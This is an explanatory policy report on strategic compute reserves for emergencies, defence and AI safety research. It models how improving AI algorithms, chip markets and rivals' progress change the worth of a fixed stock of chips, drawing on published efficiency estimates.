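# Strategic compute reserves and their value as AI algorithms become more efficient

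## What a compute reserve is and why one would be held

A strategic compute reserve is a stock of computing capacity that a government, or another body with a public task, can call on for a stated security or safety purpose. The idea comes from older reserves of oil, medicines and aircraft. US science agencies drew up a plan for one in 2021, after researchers had used supercomputers to help study the coronavirus. By 2026 AI companies and defence analysts were asking for a similar reserve so that the military would not run short of capacity for AI models in a war.

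The value of a compute reserve changes as methods for building and running AI models improve, a kind of change that holders of oil reserves seldom have to consider. Because of these improvements, today's chip will probably do more useful work in three years than it does now. Other chips will also do more, and some of them will be newer and faster. A reserve can therefore become more useful in absolute terms while falling behind what an emergency demands.

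### The basic terms

Compute is the usual short word for computing capacity. For hardware it means operations per second, an operation being one small piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a job it means the total number of operations from start to finish. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would finish a job of 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. (Real machines rarely hold their top speed, so the job would take longer.)

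Most AI work runs on specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Large jobs need many chips at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, usually inside one data centre because communication over distance is inefficient. Ten thousand GPUs on a fast network in one building form a cluster, but they would hardly count as one if they sat on separate office desks with ordinary internet links between them.

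Training builds an AI model, for example by feeding it millions of satellite photographs until it can recognise a tank. Inference runs the finished model, for example to check whether this morning's photograph shows a tank. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, as Sastry and colleagues note, while a single act of inference takes little compute. But many copies of a model can run at the same time, so inference can use a lot of compute in total. A crisis of days or weeks leaves little time to train anything large, so a reserve for short emergencies would mostly run models that already exist.

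Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a given number of operations yields. Suppose training a model to pass a certain exam took 100 units of compute in one year and takes 25 units three years later. Efficiency on that exam has risen fourfold without any change in hardware. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, brought a gain of this kind.

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. If $30,000 buys a chip twice as fast as the one it bought two years earlier, price-performance has doubled.

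Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. After the fourfold gain in the exam example, a thousand chips can do the work of four thousand running the base-year algorithms. The multiplier is specific to the task on which it was measured, so a technique that reduces the compute needed to train chatbots may not help a model of ocean currents.

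The holder of a compute reserve can run more efficient algorithms on the chips it already has, but it benefits from better price-performance only if it buys new chips. If it doesn't buy any, better price-performance helps only the other organizations that do.

### Four purposes

Advocates of compute reserves want them for rather different things, and a reserve that suits one of these aims may suit another badly.

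Providing extra capacity in a civil emergency is the oldest of the four reasons for holding a reserve. Researchers may suddenly need to simulate the spread of a disease, the path of a hurricane or the ash from a volcano, and no agency would buy enough machines for its worst week and leave them half idle for the rest of the decade. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from the US body that coordinates federal science policy, proposes a standing arrangement for such cases. A pilot office under NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, has taken up the plan. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), a US defence research institute's summary of a tabletop exercise, records that the reserve's final focus and scope were still undecided.

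Dedicated capacity for defence and intelligence agencies has drawn the most attention in 2026. In a letter to Congress, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a "dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centres, energy and operators. He argues for holding capacity in advance because new models arrive every few months, while new data centres take much longer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it would supply some of the models run in those data centres. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for "government-owned AI infrastructure". DefenseScoop, a trade outlet, also describes compute as a "major bottleneck" for military AI, and Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, reports a retired general's view that a shortage would be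 "catastrophic".

According to the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a US policy group that wants a reserve, the military's daily use of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) rose by 4,425% during the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and peaked at 20 billion a day. If the percentage compares the peak with the level beforehand, it is so large partly because the military started from only about 440 million tokens a day. Even so, use rose 45-fold within six weeks, and a data centre takes far longer than that to build. The figure is of little help in deciding how large a reserve should be, because it measures what commanders used and not what they needed.

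A third kind of reserve would hold chips back to control the pace of AI development. Sastry and colleagues describe, though not all of them endorse, a government-run reserve that would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them to the market at a chosen rate. Unlike a flood-modelling reserve, which must be usable on the day of the flood, this reserve works as long as nobody trains a frontier model on it. Better algorithms pose a problem for this kind of reserve that they don't pose for the others, because they speed up AI development on all the chips the government didn't buy.

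Capacity for safety research would go to people who study how AI systems behave and how to keep them under control. Sastry and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, in which countries would pool money for a large shared computing facility. Companies own far more AI compute than universities do, and academic groups cannot run some experiments on large models. This capacity would be more a steady allotment than an emergency stock. It still counts as a reserve here because someone has to keep it available for a stated purpose when other users would pay more for it.

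The same machines could in principle serve several of these aims. For example, a cluster running safety experiments could switch to hurricane forecasting for a week. Whether it would do so depends on who owns the chips and what the current users have agreed to.

### Three forms

The simplest compute reserve is a stock of chips that the holder buys, installs and keeps idle until an emergency. No existing users then have to be removed to free up capacity. But the holder pays for hardware that ages while idle, and large purchases are likely to raise chip prices for everyone else. Hardly anyone proposes keeping a reserve entirely idle. The pace-control reserve comes closest, but even there Sastry and colleagues would let the operator recover some of the cost by running graphics work or less risky AI projects on the chips in the meantime.

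A reserve can also consist of chips in daily use that are subject to a recall right, a right to take back capacity that others use in normal times. In the federal blueprint, for example, agencies could receive money for extra capacity on their new machines, use that capacity for their own missions, and owe the reserve a much larger share of the machine in an emergency. The hardware is useful between emergencies, and the staff know it works because they use it every day. But a recall interrupts the users' work. A climate group that would lose its machine for two months will have reasons to argue that the emergency is not serious enough to justify a recall.

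With contracted capacity, the holder of the reserve pays for access to computers that somebody else owns. One version is the capacity option, in which the holder pays a fee for the right to buy computing capacity later on agreed terms. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the Pentagon to negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance. It also wants the Pentagon to secure and certify them in peacetime, because without certification they could not take on classified work in a war.

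Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report that relays Politico, describes a company called National Compute that pools computing capacity from several providers and offers it to researchers, firms and government agencies. Users can buy what they need or reserve capacity for bigger projects. The company aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030 (data-centre operators often state size as electrical power) and has 750 megawatts allocated so far. This is not an emergency reserve, and turning it into one could be difficult because, according to the same report, the large providers often prefer long-term contracts with the biggest AI laboratories. A government that wants capacity in a crisis may find that other customers have already paid for it.

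The line between a recall right and a contract is blurry. Both the federal blueprint and the Special Competitive Studies Project cite the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which has features of each. Under that scheme, US airlines make aircraft available to the military in a crisis. Who replaces the old chips probably matters more to a reserve's value over time. The holder of an idle stock must buy the replacements itself, with no results from the last purchase to justify the spending. A commercial provider replaces chips anyway to keep its other customers, but it will charge for this, and the contract has to entitle the government to the new machines as well as the old ones.

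### Why stored chips differ from stored oil

Compute is most often compared to oil. Lehane cites the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledges differences. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that compute resembles oil because a few suppliers dominate, which lets a state control who gets the resource. It puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80–95% and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of leading-edge logic chip production at about 90%.

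The parallel with oil reserves explains fairly well why a government might fear being cut off, but it is a poor guide to storage. A barrel of crude will, for practical purposes, give the same heat in ten years as it does today. Oil does have its own version of algorithmic efficiency, since a truck with a better engine goes further on the same barrel. But engines improve slowly, and a relief truck driving to a flooded town is just as useful if someone else has a better engine.

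Barring faults, a chip can perform as many operations per second five years after purchase as it could on the day it was bought. The amount of useful work those operations do depends on the software. Better algorithms can increase it, but it can also stagnate if new models need more memory than the chip has. Meanwhile, the chip falls behind newer ones, which is why Sastry and colleagues expect the chips in a pace-control reserve to lose value while they are held.

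Newer chips can be worse for some work, though. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal, needs double-precision arithmetic. This handles very large and very small numbers without losing accuracy to rounding, but AI gains much less from it. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that double-precision performance has by some measures declined in Nvidia's Rubin generation of chips. A machine that an AI company considers obsolete might therefore stay useful to a weapons laboratory for years.

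A compute reserve also differs from an oil reserve in that unused computing time can't be saved for later. A thousand chips that sit idle for a year still provide only a thousand chips' worth of operations per second once someone switches them on. The size of a compute reserve is therefore a rate, and whether it is large enough depends as much on the deadline as on the amount of work to be done. Using the chips in the meantime takes little away from the reserve, apart from wear, as long as their users can be moved off in time.

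It is hard to judge a reserve's value without knowing its purpose. One working measure is the coverage ratio, which is the work a reserve can do divided by the work the emergency requires. The reserve is large enough if this ratio is at least 1.

Take a fixed task, meaning a job whose required result does not change over time. A health ministry wants to screen a set list of drug compounds, to a set accuracy, within 20 days, and its reserve would need 40. The coverage ratio is 0.5. Three years later, better algorithms reach the same accuracy with an eighth of the operations. The same chips finish in 5 days, and the ratio is 4. (The figures here are invented.)

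The same chips could instead be used for a competitive task, where success depends on doing better than a rival who is also improving. For example, they might search the country's software for flaws while a hostile state searches for the same flaws to exploit. Both sides begin with equal clusters, so the ratio is 1 if keeping pace with the attacker counts as enough. After three years both sides have the better algorithms, which cancel out, but the attacker has also replaced its chips with ones three times as fast, so the ratio has dropped to a third. If the crisis had come in the first month, the results would have been reversed, with the reserve keeping up with the attacker but falling short of the health ministry's needs. The evidence therefore has to show which task a reserve is useful for, compared with whom, and at what date.

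## Formal models of what a fixed stock of chips is worth as algorithms improve

Better algorithms let the health ministry in the earlier example finish well before its deadline but didn't help the defenders searching for software flaws. A short model of how money turns into AI performance explains both results. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) developed it in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to study how AI capabilities spread from big developers to small ones, but with one change their equations also fit a reserve.

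### From dollars to performance

An organisation spends i dollars on compute to train a model. Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys. This is the compute budget b:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations yield:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting for b gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something measurable, such as the share of test images a model labels correctly. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, which are the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance tends to rise smoothly, while a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes a threshold.

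Both functions improve over time, so the same spending gives a higher p each year. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer can train a better model over time on the same budget. Both effects describe the same shift in the curve, so an advance that improves a developer's next model also makes its previous one cheaper for others to reproduce.

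Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had introduced both effects for data. Suppose a model trained on d examples reaches performance f(d), which always rises with d. In one of their versions, a better method has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by a, where a is greater than 1, so performance becomes f(a·d). The new method then needs only d/a examples to match the old performance f(d), and with all d examples it reaches the higher f(a·d). The same algebra works for compute, with operations in place of examples and the efficiency gain since a base date, A(t), in place of a.

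Pilz and colleagues then follow a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large investor reaches some "Capability X" first, followed by the company and then the individual, by which time the large investor is far beyond X. This sequence depends on the strong simplifying assumptions that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same algorithms and hardware, and nobody can use a model they didn't train. Tucker and colleagues likewise assume that all actors have the same algorithms.

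### One purchase of chips

An actor in this model spends the same sum in every period and gets better chips for it each time. For a reserve that bought C chips once, f_h is constant and only f_a improves. Its effective compute is A(t)·C, and its coverage ratio is

A(t)·C / R(t)

where R(t) is the work the emergency requires, in the same units.

Suppose A triples and R grows fivefold every year. (These rates, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.) A reserve that exactly meets the need today meets 60% of it after one year and 0.6³, or about 22%, after three. By then the reserve can do 27 times as much work as when it opened, but the emergency requires 125 times as much. Starting with twice as many chips would only delay the shortfall by about 16 months. To keep the ratio at 1, the holder would have to enlarge the stock by two-thirds every year.

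Fivefold growth is less extravagant than it may look, because A and R are not independent. An agency that once faced two groups able to automate cyberattacks may face twenty after the access effect has made the necessary models cheap, and the performance effect makes each group's attacks more competent. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in this way. One algorithmic advance can therefore raise both the numerator and the denominator, and it's an open question which rises more.

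As algorithms improve, a fixed reserve can do more work even while its share of the world's compute shrinks. If a reserve starts with 1% of the world's compute, algorithms improve threefold a year, and the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then after three years the reserve can do 27 times its original work. Its share, however, has fallen to about 0.06%, because the world's stock is 2.5³, or 15.6, times as large. Algorithmic progress doesn't affect this share if it reaches everyone's chips equally. The relevant measure of the reserve's value is the 27-fold increase in work if the task is fixed, but its share of compute if the task is competitive.

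### Fixed tasks, rivals and ceilings

The table shows the coverage ratio of a fixed stock of chips, starting from 1, with A tripling every year. In the competitive column, the rival gets the same algorithms and its hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, the required work grows fivefold for two years and then stops.

| Years since purchase | Fixed task | Required work grows fivefold a year | Competitive task | Task that reaches a ceiling |
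|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.08 |

Even for a fixed task, a ratio below 1 can mislead, because the value of unfinished work depends on the task. Screening 90% of a set of compounds may provide 90% of the value, but completing 90% of a training run may provide almost none if the model must pass a threshold before anyone can use it.

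In the competitive task, if the rival has C_r chips of the same speed, R is A·C_r and the ratio reduces to

A·C / (A·C_r) = C / C_r

If the attacker and defender use the same algorithms, better algorithms don't change the ratio of the defender's capacity to the attacker's. Tucker and colleagues make the same point about winner-take-all markets, where better data efficiency leaves the ranking of firms unchanged. Even a ratio slightly below 1 may be a serious disadvantage. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can decide who gets the profit. But many contests involve luck, and in those a defender with 95% of the attacker's capacity would probably win nearly half the time.

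In the ceiling case, the reserve fails for two years and then recovers without further purchases. Pilz and colleagues describe two kinds of ceiling. Sometimes a model can't get more accurate because it has extracted everything relevant from its data, and sometimes greater accuracy is possible but benefits nobody. For example, a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise twenty commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, everyone else can catch up.

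How long the catching up takes matters a great deal to the holder of ageing chips. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts there and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. They measure performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text. Loss falls towards a floor as effective compute C grows:

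L = L₀ + K·C^(−α)

L₀ is the floor, K is a constant and α is 0.155. If algorithms improve by a factor g_a each year, hardware by g_h and the bigger developer's spending by g_i, and both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

K·C₀^(−α) · [(g_a·g_h)^(−αt) − (g_a·g_h·g_i)^(−αt)]

Both terms in the bracket start at 1 and shrink toward zero, the second faster than the first, so the gap between them widens, peaks and then narrows. With the values Gundlach and colleagues use (2.8 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware), the gap peaks a little over three years after the start. With an older estimate of α, they get about ten years, so the date is too uncertain to plan around.

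A reserve does worse than the model's $1,000 developer, whose money buys newer hardware over time. Removing hardware improvement (g_h) from the reserve's term moves the peak gap to about 3.8 years and makes it about 40% larger. More than half of that peak gap remains after ten years. The gap eventually closes, but the holder may well have scrapped the chips by then.

All three researchers also worked on a sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), about which performance measures let the small developer catch up. They prove that the small developer eventually catches up on every measure with an upper bound. For measures without one, and under a mild condition on how they grow, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This is very demanding, because raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations,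 a factor of 100,000, raises log log C only from about 3.83 to 4.05.

Whether a capability has a ceiling can also depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and the steps are independent. It has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, or about 690 if its accuracy rises to 99.9%. Someone who checks the work after every step gains less than one percentage point of accuracy, but someone who wants to hand over a long job can hand over one ten times as long at the same odds. Fogelson and colleagues make this argument with two software engineers, one who cares about accuracy over a set interval and one who wants the longest possible task. A reserve for classifying chest scans could therefore be near its ceiling while a reserve for repairing power grid control software is far from one, even if both run the same model.

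Extra chips can still be useful after model quality reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large investor whose models are no better than anyone else's can still run more copies of them. Even if the best available scanner can't be improved to find more flaws, the defender still has to run it on every hospital and water company in the country.

### What the market would pay for a chip

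The coverage ratio measures how useful the chips would be in an emergency. It doesn't determine what a chip earns in the market, and the ratio and those earnings can move in opposite directions.

Let M be the total stock of chips on the market, all alike, and hold it constant. Each chip supplies A units of effective compute, so the market supplies A·M. Buyers respond to the price P of one unit according to

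Q = k·P^(−e)

where Q is the quantity they want, k is the general strength of demand and e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a study of cryptocurrency mining, use the standard terms: demand is elastic if e is above 1 and inelastic if it is below. Setting Q equal to A·M and solving for the price gives

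P = (k / (A·M))^(1/e)

One chip supplies A units, so it earns

V = A·P = A^(1−1/e) · (k/M)^(1/e)

With k and M constant, a chip's value is proportional to A^(1−1/e), where e is the elasticity. Suppose efficiency triples, so each chip produces three times as many units. If e is 2, the price per unit falls to 58% of its old level and the chip earns 1.73 times as much as before. If e is 0.5, the price falls to a ninth and the chip earns a third as much. If e is 1, the chip's earnings don't change.

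Because the number of chips is fixed, each chip earns more only if buyers as a group spend more on compute. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, proves that when demand is elastic, a lower price raises total spending. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same condition to companies that pay for AI by the token, and divides their response to cheaper tokens into two parts. A company can sell more of its product, and it also redesigns its systems so that each unit of product uses more tokens. The first response is typically moderate, according to the paper, so if demand is elastic overall, the second response is probably much of the reason.

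Estimates of the elasticity of demand fall on both sides of 1. Hull and Sattath found an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, while more recent cloud studies give averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of machines, and about 0.5 in another setting. Hull and Sattath caution that none of these estimates covers compute in general. For language models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1. At 1.1, tripling efficiency would raise a chip's earnings by only about 10%. It is therefore uncertain whether efficiency gains raise or lower a chip's earnings, though these estimates give little support for the very large gains at e = 2. Long-run elasticities could be higher, since firms need time to redesign their products.

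*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that demand from reasoning models, which use additional compute to work through a problem before answering, has no natural saturation point as long as more compute gives better results. That is a decent reason to expect R to keep growing, but it doesn't show that e is above 1. A laboratory could have endless uses for compute and still spend the same ten million dollars a year on it as algorithms improve, in which case its elasticity is exactly 1.

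A better method that multiplies the value of every training example doesn't necessarily make one more example worth more than before, as Tucker and colleagues say it does. If the method multiplies each example's value by a, the gain from one more example is a·f′(a·d), where d is the number of examples and f′ is the slope of the performance curve. The factor a raises the gain, but the curve is flatter at a·d than at d. When the same formula is applied to chips, using the loss curve from Gundlach and colleagues, the flattening outweighs the factor a. After efficiency triples, the next chip reduces loss by about 16% less than it would have before.

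The assumption that M is constant is false. If the stock grows 2.5-fold each year while efficiency triples and k stays the same, a chip's earnings fall unless e is above about 1.8. New uses for AI also raise k, which increases earnings. Observed rents reflect all of these influences, so e can't be estimated from rents alone.

If demand is inelastic, with e = 0.5, a reserve's chips lose two-thirds of their earning power while doing three times as much of any fixed task. An accountant would therefore write down their value even though they had become more useful. Elastic demand creates a different problem for a reserve that relies on recall rights, because the people who use the chips in normal times lose more when the government takes them back.

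### When the algorithms are not shared

A cancels in the competitive task only if it is the same for both sides. Pilz and colleagues themselves doubt that it is, noting that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. With separate efficiency gains for the reserve and its rival, the ratio becomes (A/A_r)·(C/C_r). If a government reserve relies on published methods that improve twofold a year while its rival's private methods improve threefold, three years of progress multiply the ratio by a further (2/3)³, or 0.30. This lowers the 6% in the table to about 2%.

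Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much private methods matter. For 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, they related each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to its training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

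A reserve is usually small by frontier standards, so it is likely to operate at the scale where know-how matters most. A modest cluster run with an efficient developer's methods could outperform a much bigger one run without them. The 61-fold figure needs some caution because it comes from one test, and because Mertens and colleagues count better data and the use of larger "teacher" models to train smaller ones as part of a developer's advantage. The smaller model's total doesn't include the compute that went into its teacher, so some of the apparent efficiency may come from compute that someone else supplied.

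Fogelson and colleagues also cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones, which complicates treating A as one number for everybody. A method that triples the effective compute of a huge cluster might only double that of a reserve, even if its inventors publish every detail. Their long-run result still holds in this case, and it holds under secrecy too as long as some progress is shared, but it gives little assurance about a reserve that needs to work in year three.

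### Limits on data, and models that others have trained

Pilz and colleagues assume that developers always have enough training data, though they cite a projection that high-quality language data could run out by 2026. A reserve is more likely to face a shortage of data on the specific problem it is being used for. In the second week of an epidemic, for example, there may be only forty samples of the new virus, and more chips can't supply more samples. The project can then make no progress even with a coverage ratio of 10. Methods that learn more from each sample would help, an effect that Tucker and colleagues model with f(a·d).

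The simplification that matters most for short emergencies is that actors can use only the models they train. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. The operators of a reserve too small to train such a model can download it and start work the same day. The relevant f_a is then the efficiency of inference, and R is the number of answers the emergency requires within the deadline.

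Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a user who cuts the cost of inference tenfold can run a model ten times larger, but that training a model of that size optimally takes about 100 times the compute. For a small reserve, this means the gap in what a fixed budget can run closes much faster than the gap in what it can train, until the user is running the best available model. They assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several measured price trends. Part of that growth comes from new hardware, which doesn't help a holder of old chips. Dividing by their hardware factor of 1.4 still leaves growth of about 6.4 times a year.

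The calculation assumes that the reserve can run the best model, but developers may keep their strongest models private. The reserve could pay to use such a model on the developer's servers, but then its own chips would go unused and the developer would control access. Fogelson and colleagues note that open models have often matched expensive private ones within a year, which is fast enough for hurricane forecasting but possibly too slow for responding to a cyberattack. An attacker can also download the same open weights as the defender, and if both run the same model, the one with more chips can search more code.

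## Measurements of algorithmic progress

The worked examples so far have assumed that better algorithms triple the useful work a chip can do every year, but published estimates go much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A job that needs 1,000 chips today would need 37 after three years at the slowest rate, and a single chip in less than two years at the fastest.

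Some of this spread is statistical error, but much of it arises because researchers measure different quantities under the same name. The holder of a compute reserve benefits from gains in only some of these quantities.

### Early estimates

The usual method is to fix a level of performance and compare the compute needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year.

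The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance target. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could reach it with slightly more compute. If the target is so hard that an early model might not have reached it with any realistic amount of compute, algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. Pilz and colleagues cite another estimate, for image classification, in which compute requirements halved every nine months, a reduction of about 2.5x a year. The holder of a reserve knows what performance its own task requires, so it can look for a rate measured near that level.

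For language models the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from a known formula for a model's error L in predicting text:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" starts from an equation for a model's error, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2023 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. When fitted to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, the equation implies that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months. This is a gain of 2.8x a year, which most people round to 3x,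 and roughly 22,000x over the whole period.

This regression method has trouble separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, because newer models were usually also bigger.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones, so few tests cover a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. Each model has a capability q, each benchmark has a difficulty d, and the expected result is

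score = σ(s·(q − d))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and s sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

To separate algorithms from compute, they wrote capability as

q = k·ln F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in one family share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

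The range around this figure is 1x to 50x, mostly because estimates of k differ across the three model families. The original Llama models give 5x, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, with only four models in each family. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be 4x or 5x.

In the same data, the performance effect is about 0.3 units a year, which is how much algorithms alone raise capability when training compute is held constant. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year. An organisation that trains on the same chips every year would therefore keep improving, but would fall behind the leaders by about 0.25 units a year, a little under half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

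MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16x to 60x a year. Researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed international limits on AI training. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the tuning that follows the main training run, and fits a trend line to the models that needed the least training compute for their capability.

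This rate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after another developer has already reached it. Advancing the frontier is harder, partly because the leader has no better model to learn from, while a follower can use distillation, in which a model learns from a larger "teacher" model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute isn't counted. The first developer to reach a capability probably also uses more compute than necessary, because it is in a hurry and doesn't yet know which parts of its method matter.

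Estimates also depend on which models are tracked. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

The 60x figure may be too high even for catching up. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post doubt it, although one finds 16x to 26x reasonable for some levels of capability. Developers may tune later models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length. This improves the models, but it shifts some of their compute use from training to inference, which is not included in a measure of training compute.

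A rate of 16x could be about right if a ministry wants its reserve to provide last year's best capability and is legally allowed to copy from the models that have it. If it wants to match this year's best model, it should plan on a rate closer to 6x or less.

### Which inventions produced the gains

Regressions on past models can't show which inventions made algorithms more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the inventions directly. They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and measure the effect. They varied a small Transformer's activation function, its encoding of word order, its normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), its learning-rate schedule and the optimiser that adjusts its parameters. After each change, they measured how much compute the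 model needed to reach the same error.

Most of these improvements gave a gain of less than 2x. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the move to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7x gain over an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. But when the researchers combined the changes in one model, they measured only 7.9x. The improvements overlap, so a planner who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers will overestimate the total.

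Some advances were too hard to test in this set-up, so the paper uses estimates from other papers: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), up to 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

To test whether the missing gains appear only at larger scale, the researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted the results to the loss curve from the previous section, L = L₀ + K·C^(−α), where C is training compute and the floor L₀ is set at 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. A Transformer without four of the main post-2017 improvements had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089, so those improvements help by about the same factor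 at every size.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its scaling exponent is 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77x.

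At the 2023 level, which they take to be 1.3 × 10²² operations, the estimates are:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6x |
| All together | about 3,360x |

The balance in the second row is between model size and data. Until 2022, the advice to developers was to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. That year, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compare the gains by their logarithms because the gains multiply. On that measure, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the move and the rebalancing together account for 88%.

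A total of 3,360x corresponds to about 2.1x a year, and 22,000x is still 6.5 times larger. The 22,000x figure may be too high. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between model size and efficiency could lower it by about a factor of ten, which would put it below their own estimate.

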